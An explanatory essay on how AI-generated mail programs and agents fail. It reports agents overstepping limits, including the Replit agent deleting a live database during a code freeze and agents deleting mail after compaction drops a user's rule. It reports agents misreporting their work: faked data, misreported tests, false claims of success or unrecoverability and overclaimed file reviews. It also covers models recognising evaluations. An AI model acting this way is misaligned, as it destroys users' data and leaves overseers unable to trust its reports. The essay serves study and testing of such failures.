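People noticed the news errors because many of them received the same alerts, and because the BBC could compare the alerts with its own headlines. Only one person sees a summary of Lee's email, and that person may read it instead of the email. Suppose Lee writes, "I'll return the deposit once you've had the carpet cleaned", and the summary reads "Lee will return the deposit". Every word of the summary comes from the email, but a tenant who reads only the summary won't know to have the carpet cleaned.

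Public measurements of how often summaries of private mail go wrong are scarce, and Apple's case gives no rate.

### False claims of success

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-English requests. In this case the agent could also change the app's live database. It deleted that database, which held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr. This happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software.

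TechSpot reports that, before the deletion, the agent had concealed bugs, produced fake data and misreported the results of unit tests (small automatic checks on parts of a program). After the deletion, it told Lemkin that he could not recover the database because Replit's rollback feature did not cover it and every version was gone. Lemkin soon posted a correction, which LatestLY reproduces: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." The agent's claim also contradicted Replit's documentation. In a passage quoted by The Stack, Replit explains that a rollback reverses database changes too.

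Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". NDTV reports that he pointed to backups that users could restore with one click and promised Lemkin a refund. According to Fortune (2025), he also announced automatic separation of development and live databases and improvements to the rollback system. His statement supports Lemkin on the deletion and the possibility of recovery, but the accusation that the agent tried to hide the deletion rests mainly on Lemkin's posts and screenshots.

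Gizmodo describes a screenshot in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked" when the database appeared to be empty. That explanation, like the OpenClaw agent's apology to Yue, is poor evidence of the cause.

The agent falsely claimed that the data could not be recovered, which could have done more lasting harm than a false report of success. If Lemkin had kept believing it, he would have lost data that Replit was able to restore.

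A claim can also be false because the software changed the wrong thing. OnTimer's author later switched to Claude Code and lost a week to one bug. After each attempt, Claude answered "Perfect, I fixed it", but the app stayed the same. The author then discovered that new code was going to a backup drive while the live file never changed. The fixes may have been sound, but they weren't in the app the author was testing.

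Several studies have measured how often agents misreport their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied a problem very close to the mistaken inbox count. They asked agents to review a collection of files, for example to turn a software team's list of outstanding work into a planning brief. Every collection was small enough for the models to read in full. Records of tool calls showed which files each agent had opened, and a single distinctive line was enough to count a file as read.

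Across 12 models and 1,140 runs, the agents left at least one file unread 67.9% of the time. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap. More than half of all runs therefore ended in a misleading report. Among incomplete runs, the share of misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

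The misleading reports also hid real omissions. Smyth and colleagues had planted faults in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The models are recent, and most ran in the same software that customers use. But the researchers deliberately made the collections demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce misleading reports, so an agent asked to summarise ten emails may do much better.

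Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' claims with the state of a database after each task. In simulated customer service for airlines and shops, agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of the tasks they failed. In simulated telecom support, where the customer could also check the state of the system, they did so in 3% of failed tasks. Advani cautions that one such setting cannot prove that the customer's checks caused the lower rate. Across all 9,876 customer-service runs, including those where the agent succeeded, Advani counted 616 false claims of success, or about 6%.

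A second set of tests was closer to the tenant's situation because the agents wrote code to operate personal apps, including email and calendars. Agents recorded success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs for which they recorded an outcome. Typically, the agent had read a lot of data, changed nothing and then declared the task complete. The models were old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones.

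*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from programmers' ordinary use of coding agents. It identified 16,118 episodes in which the programmer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and in 22.58% of these the agent misreported what it had done. That share grew over the study period, which ended in April 2026, but corrections as a whole became less frequent, so false reports may not have become more common in absolute terms.

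Programmers could only object to the false reports they noticed, so the true number must be higher. A tenant who can't read code would probably notice even fewer.

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look complete, whether or not the agent did the work, but did not test this. Ordinary generated code can display false information without any such training, as the tenant's page did when it showed the "Replied" label too early.

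### Why a believable screen can do more harm than an error

If the page displays "Could not load your mail", the tenant will probably open Gmail and look, but if it displays "No unread mail from Lee", the tenant has no reason to look and may miss the inspection. The tenant might also tell a housing adviser that Lee never replied, and the adviser might write an angry letter based on that. Advani makes the same comparison between a false claim of success and a crash. After a false claim, customers believe that a company has solved their problem, and nobody investigates until the damage has grown.

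An error can do more harm than a false screen. A wrong unread count is usually harmless, but an error that hides every message on the morning of a tenancy hearing could do serious harm. People also learn to dismiss warnings that appear too often. The program can often avoid both problems by showing what it has and stating the limits, as in "Showing the 100 newest unread messages. There are more." The careless program could have shown this message, because Gmail had sent it a token for the next page.

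### Whether showing the source messages solves the problem

A common suggestion is to put the original message beside every summary, or at least a link to it, as Claude does when it cites emails. In the deposit case, putting Lee's sentence under the summary would let the tenant see the condition about the carpet, provided the page copied the sentence directly from Gmail instead of having a model retype it.

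Showing sources helps much less with the other kinds of false report. The page cannot show a source for the 240 messages it never fetched. If the data are stale, the source will also be an old copy. In Guo and colleagues' tests, an agent that had written the missing document itself could have displayed that document as its source.

Whoever checks the source also has to interpret it correctly. Advani had five models judge, from the full record of a customer-service run, whether the agent had completed the task. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, no judge scored above 0.65, even when Advani supplied the task's exact requirements. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages, and four of the five did slightly better when Advani removed those messages.

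People may do better than these models, and a three-line email is far easier to check than a long record of database requests. But a tenant who asked for a summary to save time is unlikely to open every original, particularly if the first twenty summaries were right. Sources are most useful where checking is quick and a mistake would matter most, such as in a sentence about money or a date. For a label such as "Sent", the page should link to the reply in Gmail's Sent folder, because the original email from Lee can't show whether a reply was sent.

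## Why these failures are hard to foresee

Most of the faults described so far are easy to understand afterwards. Anyone who sees the test `includes("lee")` next to a message from Ashlee can work out what happened. It is much harder to predict whether a particular page contains a fault, and which one. This is partly because of the request, partly because of how models produce code and handle long tasks, and partly because of the mail itself. Each of these reasons has exceptions, some of them large.

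### What the request leaves open

The tenant's request for a page that shows Lee's unread mail, with a button that replies and archives, leaves at least six choices to the model. The code can identify Lee by name or by address, include or exclude the letting agency, reply to Lee alone or to everyone, and archive one message or the whole conversation. It can also show the final wording before sending the reply or skip that step, and archive before or after sending. Even with only two options for each choice, 2⁶ = 64 different programs would fit the tenant's request.

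The order of sending and archiving matters, though it looks like a technicality, because archiving first can hide a message that nobody has answered. If the page sends first and the archiving fails, the message stays in view, and the worst likely result is a second reply. An experienced programmer would choose to send first, but the tenant probably wouldn't realise that there was a choice.

In *Guru*, Darnell and Whitcomb (2026) give a small example of how much a model fills in. They used three short prompts to ask Claude Code for a page of Kafka quotations with a button that picks one at random. They then had it summarise the conversation as a single prompt from which it could rebuild the app. The summary specified exact colour codes, a maximum width of 680 pixels and a subtitle, none of which they had requested. Such choices matter little on a page of quotations, but in a mail program some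 of them will determine who receives an email.

A model can ask about such gaps, and Claude Code usually responded to Darnell and Whitcomb with questions or suggestions. It can also fill most gaps correctly by following convention, since hardly anyone wants a reply button that emails strangers. But the tenant can only answer the questions the model asks. A written summary of the choices would also help, if the tenant noticed "match sender name" among minor details such as font size and header colour.

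### Different programs from the same request

A language model writes code one token (a word or part of one) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one, partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) credits Ouyang and colleagues with the first systematic study of how this randomness affects code. They sent ChatGPT the same requests repeatedly and found that its programs varied in correctness, style and complexity. *Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models in Automated Bug Injection* (2025) compared generated programs character by character and found that their similarity was high and steady at temperature 0 but much lower at temperature 1.

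Even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token, a model that runs on a company's servers often writes different programs in response to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, attributes this to the way servers process requests from many users together, in batches whose size depends on how busy the service is (quoted in Willison, 2025). The batch size can change the order in which the computer adds up long series of numbers, and because the computer rounds after each addition, the order affects the last digits. In standard computer arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A difference that small can change which token is picked only when two tokens are almost equally probable, but everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token.

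To get around this, *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) suggests running an open model locally with extra controls, or storing the model's responses and reusing them. The tenant can get much the same benefit by saving the finished page, because saved code stays the same until somebody regenerates it.

Many of the differences don't matter. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, at temperature 0, wrote between 6 and 11 different versions of the code in each experiment. All were correct and differed only in things like variable names and comments. When Darnell and Whitcomb rebuilt their quotations app from the summary, Claude Code produced the same app. IBM's Bob, another coding system, produced one that looked different but worked the same.

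This is good evidence that a current model behaves consistently when its instructions specify what the program must do. In the first study, the model had tests to satisfy, and Darnell and Whitcomb gave it a detailed specification. The tenant's sentence has neither, so one version of the page might match Lee's address and the next the name.

Wording that seems irrelevant may also change the result. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested one Claude model on ten programming problems under two system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. The prompts differed only in the name they gave the agent. The estimated chance that at least one of five attempts would pass every test was 0.988 under one name and 0.793 under the other. That gap amounts to about two of the ten problems, and the researchers ran the comparison only once. The result is a reason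 to test for the effect, but it doesn't show how large the effect usually is.

Removing the randomness wouldn't remove the mistakes either. In *Studying How Configurations Impact Code Generation in LLMs* (2025), 36.4% of ChatGPT's answers were valid at temperature 0 and 37.7% at temperature 2. At temperature 0, ChatGPT got one fairly simple piece of code wrong in all ten attempts, repeating some of its mistakes. Those success rates are out of date, but a model can still be wrong every time even if its answers don't vary.

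### Trial data and real data

The tenant may well test the page before relying on it, perhaps with three messages from a friend posing as Lee. Each test message has only one sender and one recipient, so "reply" and "reply to everyone" do the same thing. But when Lee writes to all six flats about the boiler and the tenant answers with a complaint about the rent, "reply to everyone" also sends the complaint to the other flats.

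Shared conversations cause other trouble. If three neighbours answer Lee's message, a page that shows the latest text in each conversation may display a neighbour's words under Lee's name. Archiving the conversation would also archive the neighbours' messages. Names also vary more than they appear to in a trial. Lee might appear as "Lee, Morgan" on a phone and as "M. Lee Properties" on an office computer. Some messages have no subject or no text.

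Testing the software on a copy of the tenant's real mailbox would reveal many of these problems, but the copy could not include mail that nobody had written yet, such as Ashlee's message on the Tuesday. The trial would also miss any extra recipients if the tenant checked only whether a reply arrived.

A large number of messages can change an agent's behaviour even when each one is ordinary. Yue suspected that the size of her real inbox had triggered context compaction, and later experiments provide some support for her suspicion.

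### Instructions that disappear during long tasks

With each request, an agent's software gives the model a text called the context, which contains the user's instructions, the model's own messages and the results of its tool calls. The context has a maximum length, and reading mail fills it quickly. Anthropic describes a similar case in which an agent handles customer-support tickets, and each ticket adds a classification, search results and a draft reply.

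Anthropic's *Compaction*, a guide for developers, explains how its service makes room. With an instruction to wait before deleting, the process would go like this:

1. The user writes "suggest what to delete, but don't act until I tell you to", and the agent starts reading mail.
2. The service counts the tokens in the context. By default, it starts compaction when they exceed 150,000.
3. The model writes a summary. Anthropic's default prompt tells it to include anything helpful, such as "the state, next steps, learnings etc.", but does not mention rules set by the user.
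4. The service drops everything that came before the summary.
5. The model carries on from the summary. If the summary contains "clean up the inbox" but not "don't act", the model no longer has the second instruction.

When the context fills up again, the model summarises the earlier summary along with the newer text. A rule missing from the earlier summary will not come back unless the user repeats it or the software has kept it elsewhere.

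Other companies use similar methods. OpenAI offers automatic compaction above a chosen number of tokens, and *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) reports that most popular agents rely on summaries written by a model. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate. Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, a more recent guide, describes how developers can keep the latest messages word for word or write their own summary prompt. Keeping the latest messages does not protect an instruction the user gave at the start.

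Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, built an experiment around Yue's case. They gave an agent a mailbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told to. The agent used gpt-oss-120b, an open model, and could delete mail without separate approval. The software compacted the context once, at 100,000 tokens. A scripted user then wrote "Keep going" or something similar, without approving any deletion.

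The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted mail in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was missing from the summary (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the rule was still there (8%). These percentages are less precise than the number of sessions suggests, because the 100 sessions came from 20 summaries, each continued with five different phrases.

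Repeating the rule immediately after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13. In one of these, the agent asked for confirmation while already calling the delete command. Losing the rule therefore explains much, but not all, of the problem.

Wang and colleagues also placed 15 different rules in long conversations and found that the summaries kept only 17% of them on average. Summaries of shorter conversations kept far more. In conversations between users and a tool-using agent, the share kept reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens. With one of the better summarisers, it was 59% at 50,000 tokens and 36% at 100,000 for rules given at the start. A trial with a small inbox could therefore easily miss the fault.

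In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven newer models with rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke a rule while the full text was in its context. After one compaction, the models broke rules in 30% of cases. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. To check that the missing rule was the cause, Chen gave GLM-5.1 a summary without the rule, and it broke the rule 60% of the time. When Chen restored the rule to the same summary, the model never broke it. Rules in the system prompt were also safe, because the software did not compact it.

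Chen deliberately kept the summaries very short. Allowing 300 words instead of 15 raised the share of preserved rules from 23% to 88%, so the 30% figure probably overstates the risk in products that allow longer summaries.

The most reassuring results come from *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), which examined 44 real programming sessions and found that the summaries kept 81% of the users' instructions. Much of the difference from Wang and colleagues' 17% may come from the kind of instructions involved. Wang and colleagues inserted their rules into unrelated conversations, whereas many of the real instructions described the product the agent was building, and the product's files would have reflected them.

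Summaries dropped 6.2% of instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone, such as "Don't delete anything yet."

Salle and colleagues also gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. The summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints, but on average the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth omitted about two. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. For the models with the largest contexts, compacting earlier or later barely changed the task scores, so a developer who looked only at the scores would not have noticed the missing rules. The researchers did not show that the omissions caused cheating, which had begun before the first compaction in their runs.

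Software can reduce the problem by keeping the user's rules in a separate list and adding them after every summary. This preserved more than 90% of the rules in Wang and colleagues' tests, and a similar method brought violations back to zero in Chen's.

This problem can arise while a model is writing a program, even if the finished program calls no model and so is free of it. Suppose the tenant starts by saying "never send anything without showing me the text", and then spends an afternoon changing the layout. The preview box will probably stay because it is already in the code, but if the tenant later asks for a second send button, the model may write it without a preview.

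### Code that nobody has read

A person who can read code might notice the missing preview. In *An experiment in vibe coding*, Lawson, a professional web developer, describes his wife's attempt to make a travel planner with Bolt, a service that writes apps from descriptions. She had some experience with HTML and WordPress, but the model got stuck in a loop of errors that she couldn't break. She could see that the app was broken but lacked the vocabulary to say where. When Lawson took over, he could tell when a fault was on the server, or when the model needed a screenshot to identify why the page looked wrong.

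Visible faults can be much easier to deal with than hidden privacy faults. Android Authority's *5 things I learned after vibe coding my first app* describes how a writer with almost no coding experience built a working spreadsheet analyser in Google AI Studio in under half an hour. A follow-up prompt was often enough to fix a bug. But the writer had no way of checking whether the app exposed personal information, so they didn't publish it or give it sensitive documents.

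The tenant can't take that precaution, because a mail page needs mail to be useful. The tenant also has to notice a bug before prompting the model to fix it. They can report a button that does nothing, but they won't report a reply that went to everyone when it looked like it went only to Lee.

We can't infer from these individual experiences how most people check generated code. Hardly anyone reads the code of the apps they buy, but somebody else has usually read and tested it. Lawson did something similar for his wife by having Claude write extensive tests, which he knew to ask for because of his job.

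### How small error rates add up

Suppose an agent needs 50 steps to sort a mailbox and gets each step right 99% of the time. If the steps are independent, meaning that the result of one has no effect on the chance of success in another, the chance that all 50 succeed is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times. That is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. The result is very sensitive to the error rate and to the length of the task:

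| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 81.9% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.0% |

Real steps are rarely independent. Suppose a generated script sends 50 replies, and the only risk is a 1% chance that the model put the wrong address in the code. Either all 50 replies reach Lee or none do, so the chance of complete success is 99%, compared with 60% if each reply had its own independent 1% risk. Both cases average 0.5 misdirected replies per tenant (50 × 0.01). With independent errors, about four tenants in ten would misdirect at least one reply, usually only one or two, whereas with the script, one in a hundred would misdirect all 50.

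A shared cause can make checking easier, because a tenant who looks at the address on one reply has effectively checked them all. It also makes repeated successes less informative than they seem. Jiang and colleagues criticise benchmarks for the related mistake of counting many tests of one program as separate attempts at writing it.

The chance of error can also rise during a task. In Wang and colleagues' mailbox, the agent never deleted anything without approval before compaction, but did in 30% of sessions afterwards. An error rate measured over the first 20 steps would have greatly underestimated the error rate for the rest of the task.

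Other factors make the simple calculation too pessimistic. An agent that runs a bad search can notice the odd result and search again, and most steps in a mailbox only read messages. The 60% figure is therefore a poor forecast for any particular task. It mainly shows that "99% accurate" means little without the number of steps, and that the few steps that send or delete messages need a much lower error rate than the rest, because the agent often can't undo them.

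### What is new, and what spreadsheets already taught

Models have improved quickly. In the early 2025 study of ChatGPT, fewer than four in ten answers were valid, whereas every version that Opus 4.6 wrote in the 2026 study was correct. The tasks were different, so the two figures don't show how much models improved, but few programmers would dispute that they did. Claude Opus 4.8 also oversteps less than its predecessors, according to Anthropic's own tests. Better models should make fewer coding mistakes and lose fewer instructions, but they still can't identify which Lee the tenant means if neither the request nor the mailbox contains that information.

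Ordinary software has faults too. Lawson's wife had tried commercial travel planners and given up on them because of bugs, missing features and advertising. She was happy with the generated app, which had little code and needed to suit only one person. A simple page for Lee's mail could likewise have fewer faults than a large mail program with hundreds of functions, provided someone competent had checked it.

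People without programming training have also been writing programs for decades, mostly in spreadsheets. A formula that adds up rows 2 to 100 leaves out row 101 without warning, much as the careless page left out everything after Gmail's first 100 messages. Experts make this mistake too. In 2013 the economists Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin showed that a formula in Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff's influential work on government debt had left out five countries.

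Home automation rules can also fail when they don't fully state what their writer intended. A rule that turns off the heating when everyone's phone has left the house works until a guest without a registered phone stays behind. The person who wrote the rule meant "when the house is empty", but the system can only detect phones. Email has long had automatic changes too, through filters that people set up to delete messages without a click.

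The tenant's position differs from that of someone writing a spreadsheet formula or a heating rule. Typing a formula means choosing the rows, which gives the writer at least one chance to notice a bad choice, but the tenant never sees most of the choices in the page. A formula also stays the same until someone edits it, whereas asking a model for the page again may produce different behaviour. Neither spreadsheets nor heating rules have anything like compaction, which can drop an instruction after it has worked for the first 300 emails.

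## Testing generated programs before they touch real data

Testing can catch some of these faults before they reach a real mailbox, but AI companies and researchers mostly test models, by giving them hundreds or thousands of trial requests, and not the individual programs those models write. The tenant's page is a new program, so it is untested unless the tenant or the service that generated it has tested it.

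A model can score well in tests and still write a faulty page. Suppose a model writes 1,000 mail pages in a laboratory and 990 work properly. The tenant's page will probably work too, but the score can't show whether that page is faulty. The test requests may also have been easier than the tenant's, for instance because each gave the landlord's full address.

Programs written from the same request can also differ in safety. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, selected 70 vulnerabilities that coding agents had introduced into real apps. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that let people reach data or functions that should be closed to them. The researchers restored each app's code to the point before the vulnerability appeared, then asked an agent for the same feature three times under each of eight setups. In 22% of the 560 combinations of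 vulnerability and setup, the three attempts produced both safe and unsafe programs.

### Simulated accounts

A model tested on real mail might delete some of it, so testers build imitation accounts. Two projects shaped this practice.

Ruan and colleagues released ToolEmu in 2023. It uses the language model GPT-4 to simulate every tool's response. When an agent tries to delete a file, for example, GPT-4 writes the reply a real file system might give. ToolEmu covers 311 tools and 144 test cases, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). An evaluation takes about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours in a real sandbox, an isolated environment where software runs without reaching real data or services.

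*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) explains that ToolEmu's requests come from imaginary users who mean no harm but leave out something important. GPT-4 can also invent circumstances that make a mistake more likely. For the tenant's request, it might add a second person named Lee to the address book.

Invented responses can be unrealistic, however. People who reviewed the failures ToolEmu flagged judged 68.8% of them to be real risks, so nearly a third were false alarms. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes a later simulator that keeps a record of the environment and tries each proposed change on a copy of that record. If the change breaks a rule, the simulator discards it but keeps the response the model wrote. An agent could therefore read "Message sent" when the record contains no such message.

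AppWorld (Trivedi et al., 2024) uses ordinary code instead of a model to imitate nine apps, including Gmail. According to *ProST* (2025), it has 750 tasks, and an agent typically solves one by writing about 50 lines of code. That makes AppWorld a closer match for generated software than a test of single tool calls. Once the code has run, AppWorld checks the final contents of the apps' databases against handwritten conditions. The agent can reach the right result in any way, but damage elsewhere in the databases counts against it.

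### Comparing the whole account before and after

Suppose a tester asks for a program that archives Lee's messages and then runs it on a small simulated mailbox:

| Item | Before | After | Requested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, "Boiler visit" | Inbox | Archive | Yes |
| Lee, "Rent receipt" | Inbox | Archive | Yes |
| Ashlee, "Can you cover Tuesday?" | Inbox | Archive | No |
| Automatic filter | None | Archives new mail from "lee" | No |

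The program passes if the tester checks only that Lee's messages are in the archive, but comparing the whole mailbox reveals two failures.

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) turned this into a strict rule. Its software copies every table in a simulated service's database before and after a run, then uses the entries' identifiers to list which ones the program added, deleted or changed. The program fails if it makes any change that the task doesn't require, except in fields the testers chose to ignore, such as the time of the last update. The same method could expose an invented email like the one Claude Opus 4.6 sent, because the Sent folder would contain a message that matched no original.

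Pysklo and colleagues had nine models write code to operate copies of Slack, Google Calendar, the file service Box and the project tracker Linear. The best model passed 76% of the 224 tasks and the weakest passed 29%. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 but none of Anthropic's larger models, so 76% is probably too low for the strongest models now available. They didn't test an email service. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) applies a similar approach to email, calendars, reminders and files, and hides the desired final state from the agent so that it can't work backwards from the answer.

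A tester who compares a mailbox before and after a program runs may blame the program for changes it didn't make, such as emails that arrived during the run. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) discusses a better baseline for such cases, which is the state that would exist if the agent had never acted. A tester can't replay an afternoon in a real account, but in a simulated mailbox they can run the same afternoon twice, with the same emails arriving, once with the program and once without it.

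Judging an agent by what it wrote, instead of comparing states, can be very misleading. *Learning What to Change* (2026) tested a teaching agent that answers students and also keeps records of their progress. Its answers passed in 169 of 180 trials (93.9%), but the stored records were correct in only 92 (51.1%). In 84 trials the agent made a change it should not have made. The researchers had not yet trained the agent themselves, so the rates are weak evidence about finished products.

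### What recent tests have found

*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to a real mailbox, with working imitations of Gmail, Slack, Google Calendar, Docs and Drive. It includes 20 ordinary tasks and 24 safety tasks in which an agent could do something harmful, such as deleting protected emails. With full instructions about the services, six models completed 39% to 64% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model and the agent software around it. They took harmful actions in 7% to 33% of the safety tasks.

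Models that completed more ordinary tasks were not necessarily safer. In the same agent software, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 63% of ordinary tasks and acted harmfully in 23% of safety tasks, while GPT-5.4 completed 53% and acted harmfully in 7%. GPT-5.4's harm rate was low partly because it sometimes refused to do any work. Without the instructions, all six models did almost no harm in that software, but none completed more than 8% of ordinary tasks. A model can score well on safety by doing little, so its safety score is hard to interpret without its success rate.

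When Opus 4.6 was given a one-time mailbox cleanup, it created more than 23 permanent Gmail filters. A tester who checked only the inbox would have missed them, because filters act on mail that arrives later. Li, Choe and colleagues designed the safety tasks to provoke violations, so ordinary users should expect fewer.

Repeating each task shows how consistently an agent succeeds. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 customer service and office support tasks, with 20 attempts at each. An attempt failed if the agent left any extra change behind. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts, but succeeded all 20 times on only 47.5% of tasks.

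That second figure is much higher than it would be if every task had the same 66.5% chance of success and the attempts were independent. In that case, all 20 attempts would succeed on only about 0.03% of tasks (0.665²⁰). Instead, the model did about 241 tasks correctly every time and managed the other 266 only about 36% of the time. A tenant's request could therefore be far more or far less likely to succeed than the average suggests, depending on which group it resembled. Kimi-K3's average was only nine points lower, at 57.4%, but it was fully reliable on just 17.6% of tasks.

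### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Companies also run broader tests before they release a model. In Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Opus 4.6, one model acted as an auditor. It received a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to investigate, then wrote the user's messages, made up tool results and sometimes rewound the conversation to try a different approach. Another model graded the transcript. Anthropic used about 770 seed instructions three times each, for about 2,400 investigations. The audit covered many kinds of bad behaviour, including disregard for a user's explicit limits, but did not specifically test mail programs.

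Anthropic points out that the audit is far smaller than real use, so it is "guaranteed to miss some very rare failures". A calculation with made-up figures shows how easily this can happen.

Suppose one in 2,000 generated mail programs deletes mail nobody asked it to delete. Each program then has a 0.9995 chance of being harmless. If a tester generates and runs 300 programs independently, the chance that all of them are harmless is 0.9995³⁰⁰, or about 86%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one destructive program, the tester needs to run about 6,000 (ln 0.05 / ln 0.9995).

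| Programs tested | Chance that all pass | Chance of seeing at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 86.1% | 13.9% |
| 1,000 | 60.6% | 39.4% |
| 2,400 | 30.1% | 69.9% |
| 6,000 | 5.0% | 95.0% |

A service that generated a million such programs would meanwhile produce about 500 destructive ones.

If *n* independent trials all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. For 300 trials this is 1%, so even if they all pass, almost one program in every 100 could still be destructive.

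The table overstates the chance of finding a failure when an audit repeats its scenarios. If a failure occurs only in an inbox with two people named Lee, and none of the 770 seed instructions leads to one, running each instruction three times won't reveal it. Testers can also choose awkward mailboxes instead of sampling at random. If such mailboxes made destructive programs a hundred times more common, at one in 20, 59 trials would give a 95% chance of seeing one. This is the reason to use deliberately difficult situations, as ToolEmu does, but the failure rate in such a test doesn't estimate the rate in everyday use.

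Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The UK's AI Security Institute, which examined Opus 4.6 before its release, showed it pairs of conversations and asked which was the evaluation. The model chose correctly 80% of the time. Anthropic thinks this awareness may have modestly reduced bad behaviour in its own tests. It is worth testing the finished program as well as the model, because a program that calls no model can't recognise a test and will treat a test mailbox exactly as it would a real one with the same contents.

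### Checking the code without running it

A static check examines code without running it. It can find commands that don't exist, passwords left in the code, or a request for mail that ignores Gmail's next-page token. Deng and colleagues describe an app that tried to encrypt secrets with a function called `createCipherGCM`, which its encryption library does not contain. The call failed, but the app's error handling let it continue without encrypting anything. Checking the function's name against the library's list of functions would have quickly shown that it was missing.

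The same technique is weak against the tenant's problem. A static check can show that the page contains a command to send mail, and perhaps that nothing compares the address with a fixed one first. But `includes("lee")` is valid code, and the check cannot detect that the tenant meant somebody else.

Deng and colleagues audited 200 AI-generated apps and found at least one vulnerability in 182 of them, or 91%. They had collected 9,041 apps and drew the 200 at random from the 984 that were web apps and online. Mawson (2026), in *AI app boom exposes cracks in the code*, misreports the result as nine in ten of more than 9,000 apps. The figure is probably a fair estimate for the 984, which were all open source and mostly built by Claude Code or Lovable, another service that builds apps from descriptions. It may not hold for the thousands that nobody had put online, or for a private page with one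 user. Small apps can still be unsafe, since the 15 smallest averaged about two vulnerabilities each.

Two coding agents, each with two sets of instructions, audited every app and produced 11,150 reports. After removing duplicates and faults that a person had introduced, the researchers had 2,125 candidates. An agent then tested whether each one was exploitable, and two of the researchers reviewed the remaining ones by hand, leaving 1,186. These checks removed almost half of the candidates, so anyone relying on the agents' reports alone would have had many doubtful findings.

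Such scans look for ways an outsider could misuse an app. When the tenant's page sends a reply to Ashlee, the right person is logged in, the access token is valid and the address exists, so there is no vulnerability to report. The 91% figure therefore doesn't measure how often apps take unintended actions. Scans of application code can also miss security faults outside that code. *VibeGuard* (2026) describes a leak from Claude Code in which every line of the application was sound but its packaging settings were wrong.

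### Why a program that runs may still be wrong

Zero-App OS, an experimental operating system, comes without apps. When the user types a name such as "tetris", a small language model writes the program. If the program crashes, the system passes the processor's error to the model, which rewrites the faulty part and tries again. WirelessWire's *アプリがすべて生成されるOS。AIはついにOSそのものを変えてしまった* (2026) reports the developer's own figures. The model succeeded on 18 of 73 test prompts (24.7%), with up to six attempts at each. It was much better at repairing isolated bugs, fixing 18 of 20 on the first try.

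During training, the developer rewarded the model when its programs ran normally, drew something on the screen and responded to input. None of these rewards depended on what the user had asked for. If these were the only rewards, a program that drew a bouncing ball in answer to "tetris" could have earned full marks. Repairs can miss the same error, because they begin only after a crash, and a program can draw the wrong thing without crashing.

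It is unclear what counted as success on the 73 prompts. If the developer used the same signals as in training, fewer than 18 programs may have done what the prompt asked. The low score is weak evidence about larger models, since this one is tiny and has to write in assembly language, which is close to the processor's own instructions. But the tenant's page would also earn a reward based on such signals, because it runs, draws a list of messages and responds to a click by sending the reply to Ashlee.

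Tests of whether a program works can also leave out other requirements, such as security. Mawson cites a study of 12 coding agents in which one agent, using Claude Sonnet 4, produced working solutions to 57% of programming tasks but secure solutions to only 11.8%.

### When the same model writes the code and the tests

A stricter test pairs an input with the result the program should give. For instance, the tester could give the page a message from Ashlee and expect it to be left out. The model can write dozens of such tests in seconds, and they are useful where the right answer is obvious. A page shouldn't stop working when a message has no subject, and 340 unread messages should produce a total of 340.

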